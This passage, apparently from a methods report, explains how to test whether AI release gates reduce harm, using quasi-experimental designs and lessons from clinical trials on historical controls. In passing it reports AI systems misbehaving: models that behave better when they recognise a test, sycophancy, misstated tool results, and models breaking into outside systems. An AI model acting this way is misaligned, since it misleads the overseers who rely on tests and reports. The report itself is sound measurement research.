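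A developer also has few candidates near the threshold. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, only about 10 of 100 candidates will be within 5 points of it, with about 5 candidates on each side. The randomised trial described earlier needed about 98 released models per arm. Getting that many within 5 points on each side would take about 2,000 candidates, and more if the researcher also has to estimate the slope of each line.

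Tuning is also a problem. If engineers adjust a model until it passes, the models just above the threshold include many that started below it. The table illustrates this with 40 imaginary candidates and a passing score of 80.

| Score | Candidates, by first score | Candidates, by final score |
|---|---|---|
| 76–77 | 10 | 4 |
| 78–79 | 11 | 2 |
| 80–81 | 10 | 23 |
| 82–83 | 9 | 11 |

The first scores show no break at the threshold of 80, but 2 of the final scores are just below it and 23 are just above. If candidates were equally likely to land on either side, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 50,000 times. The pile-up shows that someone retrained, retested or selected models with the threshold in mind, but not whether the models improved.

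The check is weak when few models score near the threshold. With ten such models, a split of 7 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction, happens by chance 34% of the time. The check also misses developers who tune a model until it scores well above the threshold.

A researcher can avoid much of this problem by sorting candidates by their first score, provided the developer logged it before any tuning to the test. Models that narrowly failed the first attempt then stay on the failing side, whatever they scored later. Suppose the developer retrained 90% of the models just below the threshold and 10% of those just above it, and the models just below gave 4 fewer harmful answers per 100,000. The retraining rates differ by 80 percentage points, so the estimated effect of retraining is 4/0.8 = 5 fewer harmful answers per 100,000. This calculation assumes that falling just below the threshold affects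 harm only by changing the chance of retraining.

A failed evaluation often leads to more than one measure, such as retraining, restricted access and closer monitoring. The design then estimates their combined effect and can't show which measure helped. Monitoring also makes staff more likely to notice harm, so a restricted model could appear worse than an unrestricted one only because more people are watching it.

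These obstacles are smaller for decisions within a product. Suppose a critic scores thousands of agent steps and issues a warning whenever the estimated risk exceeds 0.80. Researchers can observe and compare the results of tasks with steps that scored 0.79 and tasks with steps that scored 0.81. The estimate of the warning's effect still applies only to steps that score near 0.80.

### Looking for a break in a trend

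Researchers can also compare periods before and after the gate took effect. The outcome can then be the rate of harm across everything the developer has in use, which doesn't require outcomes for withheld models. An interrupted time series design fits the trend before the gate and checks whether the outcome departs from it afterwards. A common version is

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Gₜ + d·(t − T)·Gₜ + error

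Here Yₜ is the outcome in month t, such as harmful answers per 100,000, and T is the month the gate starts. Gₜ is 0 before T and 1 from T on. The slope b describes the earlier trend, c is the jump when the gate starts, and d is the change in slope. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the gate with an improvement that was already under way. Modelling the trend avoids this. The key assumptions are that the old trend would have continued without the gate and that nothing else changed the outcome at about the same time.

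Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, show how hard it is to establish an effect from public data. They examined 22 events in the governance of deepfakes, including state laws, platform policies and the EU AI Act. None was an evaluation gate, but a gate introduced on a single date raises the same difficulties. They used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. After adjusting the monthly figures for a general time trend, public interest in deepfakes and the availability of deepfake software, they compared the three months before each event with the three months after, which is simpler than fitting a trend around each event.

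After correction for the number of tests, adjusted risk changed significantly following only a minority of the 22 events. It fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and rose by 1.77 after Facebook's deepfake detection contest in December 2019. The changes after the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and after the EU AI Act came into force were not significant.

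Abraham and colleagues conclude that early action by platforms worked. The TikTok result is weak evidence for this, because the database averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 new deepfake incidents a month at the time. At that rate, the six months compared would include one or two.

Abraham and colleagues also caution that their windows may overlap with other events. A California law on deepfakes followed Facebook's contest by one month, so the periods after the two events share two of their three months. The problem is clearer in their separate analysis of 17 events involving self-driving cars, none of which had a significant effect. Uber's fatal crash in March 2018 and its suspension of testing days later have the same estimated change, −0.68 standard deviations, because monthly data can't separate the two events.

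Media reports of harm can also rise while the harm itself falls. After the self-driving car company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, press coverage increased and the AI Incident Database showed a slight rise in risk. But in the collision reports that California requires from companies, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. A gate that attracts publicity could likewise appear to increase harm in a database of news reports.

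### Adding a comparison group over the same period

A difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in a group without the gate from the change in the group with it:

effect = (gated group after − gated group before) − (ungated group after − ungated group before)

The groups can start at different levels. The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the gate both groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose harmful answers fall from 40 to 30 per 100,000 at a developer that adopts a gate, and from 20 to 14 at one that doesn't. The estimated effect is −10 − (−6) = −4, a reduction of 4 per 100,000.

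The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. The gated developer's rate fell by 25% and the other's by 30%. If both rates would have fallen by the same percentage without the gate, the gated developer's rate would have been 28 per 100,000, and its actual rate was 2 per 100,000 worse. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and explain why they expect parallel trends on that scale.

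The parallel-trends assumption is also doubtful if a developer adopts a gate because of an unusually bad month, since its results would probably improve even without the gate (regression to the mean). Spillover is possible too, if the ungated developer copies the gated developer's safety methods.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to an AI product. On 2 October 2023, the petition website Change.org fully launched a petition-drafting tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Australia got the tool about eleven weeks later and serves as the comparison group. The median petition was 110 words long before the tool and grew by about 54 words. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3), so there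 is no good evidence of an improvement.

Independent raters judged petitions to be better written and more persuasive when the writers had access to the tool. Before the tool arrived, such ratings had predicted which petitions would attract support, but afterwards they predicted it less well or not at all. A gate study that measured only test scores could similarly mistake higher scores for better outcomes.

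Corpus and colleagues tested the parallel trends assumption and found that, before the tool launched, trends in Australia did not differ significantly from those in the other three countries. They also ran a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with a false launch date a year before the real one, and found no effect. The earlier trends did differ for the number of people writing petitions, so they did not use the design for that outcome.

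They had hundreds of thousands of petitions but only one comparison country, so an event that affected only Australia in those eleven weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. As a check, they built a synthetic control for each of the other countries, a weighted combination of Australia, India and New Zealand chosen to match that country's earlier figures. The results were similar. Researchers who study AI developers have the same limitation, because they may have millions of conversations but only two companies to compare.

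### Choosing the start date

For the 26 weeks before the full launch of its tool, Change.org ran A/B tests in the three countries, giving the tool to some users while it tried out different instructions for the model. Corpus and colleagues did not know how many users had access during the tests. They left these weeks out of the main estimate and compared the period before the tests with the period after the full launch.

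Counting the test period as "before" would have made the estimated effect too small. Suppose the tool adds 54 words on average and half of users had it during the 26 weeks of tests. The average for those weeks would already include 27 of the extra words, so if the researchers used only those weeks as the baseline, they would find half the true effect. If they also included the 65 earlier weeks of their data in the baseline, they would find an effect of about 46 words.

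Corpus and colleagues ran an additional interrupted time series with the start of the A/B tests as the start date. This avoids a six-month gap in the series, but the estimate describes a partial and changing rollout. During the tests, the trend in comments and signatures improved slightly in the three countries, but it also improved slightly in Australia, which didn't have the tool. Without the Australian data, an analyst might have credited the tool for the improvement.

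The end date of the comparison also affects the estimate. When Corpus and colleagues extended the comparison to the end of December, the weekly effects on the text were no longer significant in the last two weeks, probably because Australians had started to use the tool.

A gate can have several plausible start dates. A developer may announce a policy in March, begin running the evaluation in May without acting on the scores, and first let a score block a release in September. Engineers may change how they train models as soon as they hear of the plan. Researchers should choose the start date before they look at outcomes, exclude the transition period if they can, and report results for other reasonable dates.

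They should also count every model subject to the gate as gated, including those that pass. Corpus and colleagues similarly measured the effect of access to the tool, because they couldn't reliably tell who had used it.

### When developers adopt gates at different times

A phased rollout can supply concurrent controls even if nobody randomised the order in which developers or product teams adopted the gate. With this staggered adoption design, a coinciding event is less likely to be mistaken for the gate's effect than in a study with one start date. The design assumes that early and late adopters would have followed parallel trends without the gate, and that late adopters don't change their behaviour in anticipation of it.

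A common mistake is to use developers that already have a gate as controls. In the table, harm would stay at 20 per 100,000 without a gate. The gate lowers it by 4 in its first period and by 8 in its second.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, gate from period 2 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Developer B, gate from period 3 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

In period 2, A's rate falls by 4 while B's stays the same, so comparing them gives the right answer. In period 3, both rates fall by 4, so B's gate seems to have no effect if A is the control. Standard regressions can include such comparisons without making this obvious. The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed a method that avoids these comparisons by estimating the effect separately for each group of adopters and each period. Corpus and colleagues used Callaway and Sant'Anna's software, although all three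 treated countries in their study started together.

The safety policies that companies have published since September 2023 would be hard to analyse as a staggered rollout, although they resemble one. The policies call for different actions, and the companies don't publish a common measure of harm. A score may also have first affected a decision months before or after the policy was published. A single developer would have much better data if it introduced the same gate in one product after another and measured harm the same way throughout.

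The table lists a study design for each kind of available data. "Failed candidates" are those that failed their first evaluation, and they have outcomes only if some version reached users.

| Developers | Gate dates | Outcomes for failed candidates | Design | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | None | Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued |
| One | One or several | Yes, with many candidates near the threshold | Regression discontinuity, using first scores | Nothing else changes at the threshold, and nobody controls the first score precisely |
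| One, with reviewers who differ in strictness | One or several | Only for those that a lenient reviewer released | Comparison of reviewers | Reviewers receive similar candidates |
| One, with several products | Several | Not needed | Staggered adoption across products | Products would have followed parallel trends |
| Several, some without a gate | One | Not needed | Difference-in-differences | Developers would have followed parallel trends |
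| Several | Several | Not needed | Staggered adoption | Parallel trends, and no change in anticipation |
| Several, all starting together | One | None | Interrupted time series | No other event affected them all at that time |

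## Comparing with models released before the gate: what goes wrong

The simplest way to judge a gate is to compare the models that passed it with a historical control, the models the same developer released before the gate existed. This comparison gives the right answer only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed between the two sets of releases, and a lot changes in AI within a year.

### Why developers use historical controls

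Using earlier models as a historical control takes almost no extra work, because the developer already has their test scores and incident records. The developer can also put every new model through the gate, so no users lose a safeguard for the sake of an experiment. A randomised trial of releases would need far more models than a frontier developer has.

Doctors have used historical controls for similar reasons. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto and Pike accept that a doctor who is convinced that a new treatment is better cannot ethically randomise patients and has to compare them with past ones. They think such a comparison can be enough if the treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Comparing with earlier models could likewise be enough to judge a gate if a harmful behaviour that used to occur in most sessions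 vanished when the gate took effect. But many harms that gates target are rare, and a fall from 40 incidents per million sessions to 20 has many possible explanations.

### What medical researchers learned

*Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared trials of six treatments that had each been tested with both randomised and historical controls. Of the 56 trials with historical controls, 44 (79%) favoured the new treatment, compared with 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%).

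The treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of trial. The results differed because the past patients used as controls had done worse than patients randomly assigned to the old treatment. Adjusting for known differences between patients barely changed the results. Some of the randomised trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit, so the 20% may understate how often the treatments worked, but that doesn't explain why the historical control groups did worse.

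The error in a historical comparison varies too much between treatments for a reader to correct it by subtracting a standard percentage. Gore (1981), in *Assessing Clinical Trials*, reports that non-randomised studies of anticoagulant drugs seemed to show that the drugs prevented 53% of deaths after a heart attack. Later randomised trials put the figure at 20%, so the drugs did help, but more than half of the apparent benefit was an error. With cisplatin-based treatment for cancer of the oesophagus, almost all of the apparent benefit disappeared. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, a study of childhood cancer trials, cites an analysis in which the odds ratio (where 1 means no effect) was 0.32 in studies with historical controls and 0.96 in randomised trials.

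One reason for such errors is that researchers choose, perhaps without meaning to, which patients get the new treatment. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) examined 145 papers on heart attack treatments. Death rates differed significantly between the treated and control groups in 58.1% of the non-randomised studies, 24.4% of the randomised studies where staff might have foreseen the assignment, and 8.8% of those where they could not. The studies covered various treatments, which may explain part of the gap. But in 58.1% of the non-randomised studies, the groups also differed significantly in at least one patient characteristic that affects survival, compared with 14.0% of the studies where staff could not foresee the assignment.

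Results can differ between periods even when the treatment stays the same. Gore describes 19 pairs of consecutive trials, collected by the statistician Stuart Pocock, that shared a treatment. In four pairs, survival on that treatment differed between the two trials at the 2% significance level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such pair on average, and four or more only about once in 2,000 times. OpenAI's deployment data showed similar changes from week to week under a single model.

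Statistical adjustment can't fully solve the problem, because researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* relays a warning that researchers who use historical controls are almost assuming they already know everything that determines how patients respond. Developers know even less about what determines how often a new model causes harm.

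Medical journals gradually published fewer such comparisons. According to *The Clinical Trial*, 22% of the treatment trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974 used historical controls and 27% were randomised. In 1979, none of the journal's 35 trials used historical controls and 57% were randomised, although 29% had no control group.

### Conditions for an acceptable historical control

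In 1976 Pocock proposed six conditions that past patients should meet before researchers add them to a control group. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) reproduces them. The table lists each condition with its counterpart for AI models.

| Pocock's condition | Counterpart for earlier models |
|---|---|
| Past patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as today's controls | Earlier models went through the same checks that an ungated model would go through now |
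| They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements | Earlier models are recent and would count as candidates under today's rule |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | The graders, prompts, tools and definition of an incident are the same |
| Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution | The models have similar capabilities, and similar people use them for similar tasks |
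| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same developer ran the tests, with largely the same staff |
| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | The developer did not change its training methods or other safeguards |

A developer that compares its own models usually meets the fifth condition, and can meet the third if it plans ahead. The fourth and sixth are much harder to meet, since the reason to release a new model is that it differs from the old ones.

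The sixth condition can be violated in subtle ways. In Pocock's example, patients join a new study faster than they joined the old one, so the investigators may have been less enthusiastic during the old study and may have selected different patients. Similarly, if a developer puts forward 10 candidates in the year before it introduces a gate and 30 in the year after, it may have switched to smaller, less risky updates.

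Hatswell and colleagues note that past data only occasionally meet all the conditions. Pocock also intended past patients to supplement a randomised control group, not to replace one. With both groups, researchers can at least check whether the past patients did unusually badly. A developer that puts every new model through its gate has no current control group for this check.

### More capable models and new safeguards

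König and colleagues describe calendar time as a prominent confound in comparisons of AI models, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. The most obvious difference is greater capability, which can raise or lower harm. A model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer false answers, which makes a gate introduced at the same time look better. But if the model is also better at hacking, it can do more damage when it misbehaves, which can hide a real benefit of the gate.

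A new model can be worse than its predecessor in one respect and better in another. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, misstated or invented tool results became much more common in real use, while needless requests for confirmation became much rarer. If OpenAI had introduced a gate between those two models, an analyst who looked only at tool results would have concluded that the gate did harm, while one who looked only at requests for confirmation would have concluded that it worked.

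Developers also tend to add several safeguards at about the same time. Anthropic announced its three measures of November 2026 together, while it was moving staff to safety and security work. If misuse of its models is lower in 2027 than in 2026, the comparison won't show how much of the fall came from any one measure. This confound usually makes a gate look more effective than it is, because developers add safeguards more often than they remove them.

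Medical researchers have the same difficulty when care improves gradually. Hatswell and colleagues give the example of stem cell transplants, where fewer patients die as doctors keep refining the procedure. If researchers compared patients who receive a new drug alongside a transplant today with patients who had transplants ten years ago, they would credit the drug with some of that progress. Similarly, the monitoring around an AI gate may improve while the gate keeps the same name.

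### Different users and different tasks

The same model can behave differently with different people. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites IatroBench, a benchmark in which researchers presented the same medical case as either a patient's question or a doctor's consultation. All five models that could be compared gave less information to the patient. If a product's users shift from doctors to patients, the average amount of medical information in its answers will fall even if the developer changes nothing.

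The comparison can be biased in either direction, depending on which users join and leave. A launch limited to vetted firms brings in careful users first, so early incident rates will probably be low. The rate may rise when the developer opens the model to everyone. People also give more capable models riskier tasks. Someone who once asked for a few lines of code may now let an agent run their servers.

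Whether a change in access confounds the comparison depends on its cause. A drop in incidents among the remaining users is part of the gate's effect if the developer limited access because of a failed test, but not if it did so because it was short of computing power. If a gate drives risky users to a competitor, the developer's incident rate falls, but total harm may stay the same.

### A fall from 40 to 20 without any gate effect

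Suppose a developer introduces a gate, and reported incidents fall from 40 to 20 per million sessions. The developer announces that the gate has halved the incident rate.

Some sessions are high-risk, for example because an agent can access payments or a company's servers. These sessions have 160 incidents per million, and all others have 10. Both rates are the same before and after the gate, so the gate has had no effect. But the share of high-risk sessions has fallen from 20% to 10%, perhaps because a new free version attracted many people who only want to chat.

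| Kind of session | Incidents per million sessions of this kind | Share before | Contribution before | Share after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 160 | 20% | 32 | 10% | 16 |
| Other | 10 | 80% | 8 | 90% | 9 |
| All | | 100% | 40 | 100% | 25 |

The change in sessions alone therefore lowers the true rate from 40 to 25 incidents per million. The developer has also replaced its grader, which caught every incident, with one that catches 80%, so the measured rate is 25 × 0.8 = 20 per million.

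The gate accounts for none of the drop of 20 incidents, which came from the changes in sessions and in the grader. The share due to each change depends on the order of the calculation. If the change in sessions is counted first, it accounts for 15 incidents and the grader for 5. If the grader is counted first, it lowers the reported rate from 40 to 32, a drop of 8, and the change in sessions lowers it from 32 to 20, a drop of 12.

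Collecting more data would not reveal the mistake. With ten million sessions in each period, the developer would count 400 incidents before and 200 after, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The confidence interval would be narrow but centred on the wrong answer, because it accounts for chance but not for changes in users or graders.

Confounds can also hide a gate's benefit. Suppose the gate halves the incident rate in both kinds of session, to 80 per million in high-risk sessions and 5 per million in the others, and the grader stays the same. If the share of high-risk sessions rises from 20% to 50%, the overall rate still rises from 40 to 42.5 per million. The developer might then drop the gate, even though it prevents half of the incidents that would otherwise occur.

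### When the test or the grader changes

A test's content can change while its name stays the same. Hatswell and colleagues warn that the definition of a "partial response" to cancer treatment may differ between old and new trials. AI tests change faster, and their results also depend on the software that connects the model to the test.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, both on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve in full. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. Only the higher score would have triggered a capability gate with a threshold of 80%. If a developer had scored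 last year's model with the standard software and this year's with the software that used OpenAI's features, up to 37 percentage points of the apparent progress could have come from the software.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol raise the same problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for the model and cautioned that the figures were not robust. An analyst who compared only one of them with an earlier model's time horizon would get a growth rate that depended partly on which one they chose.

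These scores measure capability, but Gringras found similar problems with safety tests. In a study registered in advance, he gave six models questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise how a model works on a task. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Another had a critic review the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results. The analysis covered 60,112 scored answers.

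The first two scaffolds each lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of the parts, so the model worked on something closer to an open question. A developer that started testing with this kind of scaffold in the same month it introduced a gate could wrongly conclude that the gate had made its models less safe.

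The average also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Therefore, no single correction would make scores from before and after such a change comparable.

In a further experiment with five models, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The open-ended version raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 points, but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2 points. The best model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences come from the whole procedure, including the scoring, and don't show that the models' underlying safety changed. Gringras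 planned this experiment after seeing the main results, but fixed its design before collecting the data.

The choice of grader can also reverse a conclusion. Gringras used a language model to judge whether answers were refusals. With a program that looks for keywords, he would have reached different conclusions on four of the five findings he checked. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, his account of the project, he explains that the keyword method mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. A developer that switched methods could therefore measure a change in refusals when the model had not changed.

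Simple mistakes can have effects just as large. In Gringras's study, an error in the program that extracted answers created a false gap of 48 points on one set of factual questions. He found the error only by reading the raw answers. He also had to discard 2,000 answers that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such errors are harder to find in a historical comparison if nobody kept the old answers.

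Careful evaluators have this problem too. Gringras recounts a joint exercise in which government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test with the same style of prompt. They traced the differences in their results to how they extracted answers and how long they allowed answers to be.

Gringras tested a small set of models from February 2026 on benchmarks that don't cover catastrophic risks. He built his test software with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. The map-reduce result holds without that model, but he recommends that an independent team repeat the study with software built using a different one. He also estimated how reliably a single overall safety score would distinguish models, and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. He concludes that such a score is not a sound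 basis for release decisions. For the same reason, a rise in an overall safety score after a gate is weak evidence.

### Looking harder and finding more

Developers often monitor their models more closely once they have a gate, so staff notice more incidents, which can make the gate look less effective than it is. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 60 to 40 a month, but the share that staff detect rises from 50% to 90%. The developer records 30 incidents a month before the gate and 36 after it, a 20% rise, although the true number fell by a third.

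Searching old records can have the same effect. Anthropic discovered three break-ins when it reviewed past evaluation runs. If an analyst dated them by when staff discovered them, they would seem to form a sudden cluster, although the models had caused them earlier.

Closer monitoring can also make incidents look milder on average. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* describes a medical version called stage migration, in which more sensitive diagnosis leaves patients at a given stage of a disease less seriously ill than earlier patients at that stage. Suppose a developer records 30 incidents, 15 of them severe, and better monitoring then adds 20 minor ones. The severe share falls from 50% to 30%, but there are still 15 severe incidents. The gate would look harmful if judged by total incidents and helpful if judged only by the severe share.

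### Tests that newer models know or recognise

Questions from a published test can end up in the training data of later models, which may then give the right answers from memory. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model would answer 70% of them safely. If 50 of the questions leak and the model learns the safe answer to each, its score rises to 77.5% (155 of 200) with no change in how it handles new questions. Models trained before the leak get no such advantage, so comparing them with later models makes the gate look more effective than it is.

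Developers don't need to train on the exact questions for this to happen. König and colleagues point out that newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better designs could explain this, but evidence also suggests that developers increasingly choose training data that resembles benchmark tasks. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who fine-tuned models on test-relevant data and found that such training was an important cause of the apparent efficiency gains. König and colleagues caution that this fine-tuning measures how well a model adapts to a test, which is not quite the same as what it learned in pretraining.

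A gate can make the problem worse, because engineers have a strong reason to prepare a model for a test that decides its release. Incidents in real use are a better measure in this respect, since a model can't have memorised the answers to situations that haven't happened yet.

Growing evaluation awareness has a similar effect if newer models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's audits found signs of such awareness in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Suppose, for illustration, that two models with these rates would each misbehave in 10% of situations, but never when they show signs of awareness. The older model would misbehave in 6.8% of test cases and the newer one in 5.7%. The measured rate would fall by 16%, although both models would be equally dangerous in use.

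The bias can also favour the older model. Hsu and Arnesen found that a model can score worse because it misreads a test's purpose. If newer models make this mistake more often, their scores could drop while their behaviour in use stays the same.

### Gates introduced after a bad period

Developers often add safeguards after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems. This makes the earlier models a misleading baseline. An unusually bad result is usually partly due to bad luck, so the next result would probably be better even without the new safeguards, an effect called regression to the mean.

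Suppose a developer's models cause an average of ten serious incidents a month, varying only by chance. After a month with 18 incidents, the developer introduces a gate that has no effect. The expected number for the next month is still ten. If ten occur, someone comparing the two months would conclude that the gate reduced incidents by 44%. A month with 18 or more incidents is rare, but the chance of at least one such month in three years is about 40%.

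A particular update caused GPT-4o's sycophancy, so it was not just bad luck. But few updates go wrong that badly, so the next one would probably have been less sycophantic even without the new tests.

The same thing happens to single models that a test flags. *Randomized controlled trials*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it with blood pressure. If a trial enrols only people with high readings and has no control group, their average reading will tend to be lower the second time, even if the treatment does nothing. Some of the first readings were high only because of a temporary rise or a measurement error.

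The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation in scores is stable. Suppose that 60% of the variance between models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour reflects lasting differences and 40% is noise that changes from one test to the next. If a model's first score is z standard deviations above average, its expected score on a retest is

expected retest score = 0.60 × z

A model flagged at 2 standard deviations above average is therefore expected to score 1.2 above average on a retest without any intervention, because an expected 0.8 of its first score was noise. The formula assumes that the average score stays the same and that the expected retest score rises linearly with the first score.

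Suppose models give an average of 100 harmful answers per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 20, and the flagged model gave 140. Its expected score on a retest is 124, which looks like an 11% improvement. If scores follow a normal distribution, 84% of models flagged at 140 will do better on the retest, even though nobody has changed them.

A developer that retrains only its worst-scoring models will therefore almost always see improvements. If it retrains every model above 2 standard deviations, their average first score is about 2.4 and their expected retest score is about 1.4, even if the retraining has no effect. A less reliable test makes the retraining look more successful. If only 30% of the variance is stable, a model flagged at 2 is expected to fall to 0.6.

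Regression to the mean can even hide damage done by retraining. If retraining raised the flagged model's true rate by 10 harmful answers per 100,000, its expected retest result would be 134. That is still lower than the original 140, so the developer would probably record the retraining as a success.

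## Making a comparison with earlier models more trustworthy

Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial gives every patient the new drug and takes its control group from outside the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to plan and analyse such trials in *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), which is still a draft. The FDA called it a draft in June 2026 in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list that runs to 20 October 2026, contains no final version.

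The FDA advises sponsors to deal with bias mainly through the design, because statistics alone can rarely correct for differences between periods. For an evaluation gate, that suggests the following order of work:

1. Describe the randomised trial that would have answered the question, and copy its rules.
2. Keep the old models, prompts and transcripts.
3. Put old and new models through one grader and one setup.
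4. Reweight the results to a common mix of users and tasks.
5. Check outcomes that the gate could not have affected.
6. Calculate how strong an unmeasured confound would have to be to explain the result.

### Copying the rules of a trial that nobody ran

In the first step, the analyst writes down the ideal trial and then follows it as closely as the records allow. Epidemiologists call this emulating a target trial.

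| Part of the trial | Randomised version | Version with earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every new model above a set capability level | The same level, applied to past releases |
| Groups | Chance decides which models go through the gate | All eligible releases from the year before the gate and the year after |
| Start date | First day that outsiders can use the model | The same |
| Outcome | Incidents per million sessions in the first 90 days | The same, with the same definition of an incident |

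The start date is easy to get wrong. In the FDA's example, the treated group contains only patients who lived long enough to receive the drug, while the control group contains everyone who was eligible. Early deaths count only against the control group, so the drug looks better than it is.

A staged release can cause the same error. Suppose a developer releases 20 models before its gate and 20 after. In each group it withdraws 4, including 2 within two weeks of their first release. Under the gate, those first two weeks are a limited preview. If the analyst counts gated models only from general release, the 2 withdrawn during the preview are left out. The withdrawal rate then appears to fall from 20% (4 of 20) to 11% (2 of 18), even though the gate did not change how many models were withdrawn.

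The choice of earlier models also matters. Suppose the last three had 28, 33 and 40 incidents per million sessions, and the gated model has 24. That is a 40% improvement on the worst of the three but only 14% on the best. The FDA warns against picking a control group whose results are already known. It wants sponsors to list every data source they considered, justify their choice, and settle the design without looking at the control group's outcomes.

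A developer already knows how its old models behaved, so it can't be fully blind when choosing which ones to include in the comparison. But it can adopt a simple rule, such as including every eligible release from the previous 12 months, and ask someone who hasn't seen the incident figures to apply it.

### Bridging runs

A bridging run puts old and new models through the same evaluation so that their scores can be compared. A developer can do this only if it has kept the right material. Stored transcripts let it grade old conversations again, but to run an old model on new tasks, it needs the model's weights, standing instructions, tools and settings. To reweight the results later, it also needs records of who used the model and for what. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes a related point about closed models, where other researchers can repeat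 a study only if they have its logs, prompts and metadata.

In the previous section's example, a new grader and a smaller share of high-risk sessions made reported incidents fall from 40 to 20 per million sessions, although the gate had no effect. Each period had ten million sessions, and the old grader flagged 400 incidents in the period before the gate. The new grader, which catches 80% of incidents, flags 320 of those 400 transcripts. The earlier rate is therefore 32 per million when measured with the new grader. Because 320 of 400 is a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30.4 to 33.6.

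The developer also has to check transcripts that the old grader did not flag, because the new one might flag some of them. This takes a large sample. If the new grader flags none of 300,000 transcripts, the true rate of extra flags could still be as high as 10 per million, which is half the difference under study. If it flags none of three million, the upper bound is 1 per million.

The FDA recommends that assessors judge outcomes without knowing who received the treatment, which may require judging the old cases again. The blinding described for randomised trials works here if the developer also removes dates from the transcripts. People should also label a random sample from each period, because a grader that catches 80% of incidents in an old model's plain answers may catch a smaller share in a new model's longer ones.

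The developer can also run both models on the same recent conversations, with the same software. This removes differences in users, but the models are still from different generations. If the gate led to retraining, the developer can make a closer comparison between the released model and the checkpoint that failed. Those two differ mainly in what the developer did because of the gate, so developers should keep failed checkpoints as well as old releases.

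### Reweighting to a common mix

Reweighting answers the question of what the new rate would have been if people had used the new models for the same things as the old ones. The analyst calculates the new rate for each kind of session and averages these rates using the old shares:

reweighted rate = Σ (old share of each kind × new rate for that kind)

With the new grader, the incident rate is 160 × 0.8 = 128 per million for high-risk sessions and 10 × 0.8 = 8 per million for other sessions. The table shows the full correction.

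| Figures | High-risk sessions | Other sessions | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate, old grader | 20% × 160 = 32 | 80% × 10 = 8 | 40 |
| Before the gate, new grader | 20% × 128 = 25.6 | 80% × 8 = 6.4 | 32 |
| After the gate, as reported | 10% × 128 = 12.8 | 90% × 8 = 7.2 | 20 |
| After the gate, old mix | 20% × 128 = 25.6 | 80% × 8 = 6.4 | 32 |

Compared like for like, both rates are 32 per million, so the apparent effect disappears. The gate could still have lowered the rate by almost a fifth, because with these numbers of incidents the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 per million.

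The estimated size of a gate's effect can depend on which mix of sessions the analyst chooses. Suppose the gate had halved incidents in high-risk sessions only. With the old mix, the rate would fall 40%, from 32 to 19.2. With the new mix, it would fall 32%, from 20 to 13.6. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations, so the analyst should choose the mix before seeing the results.

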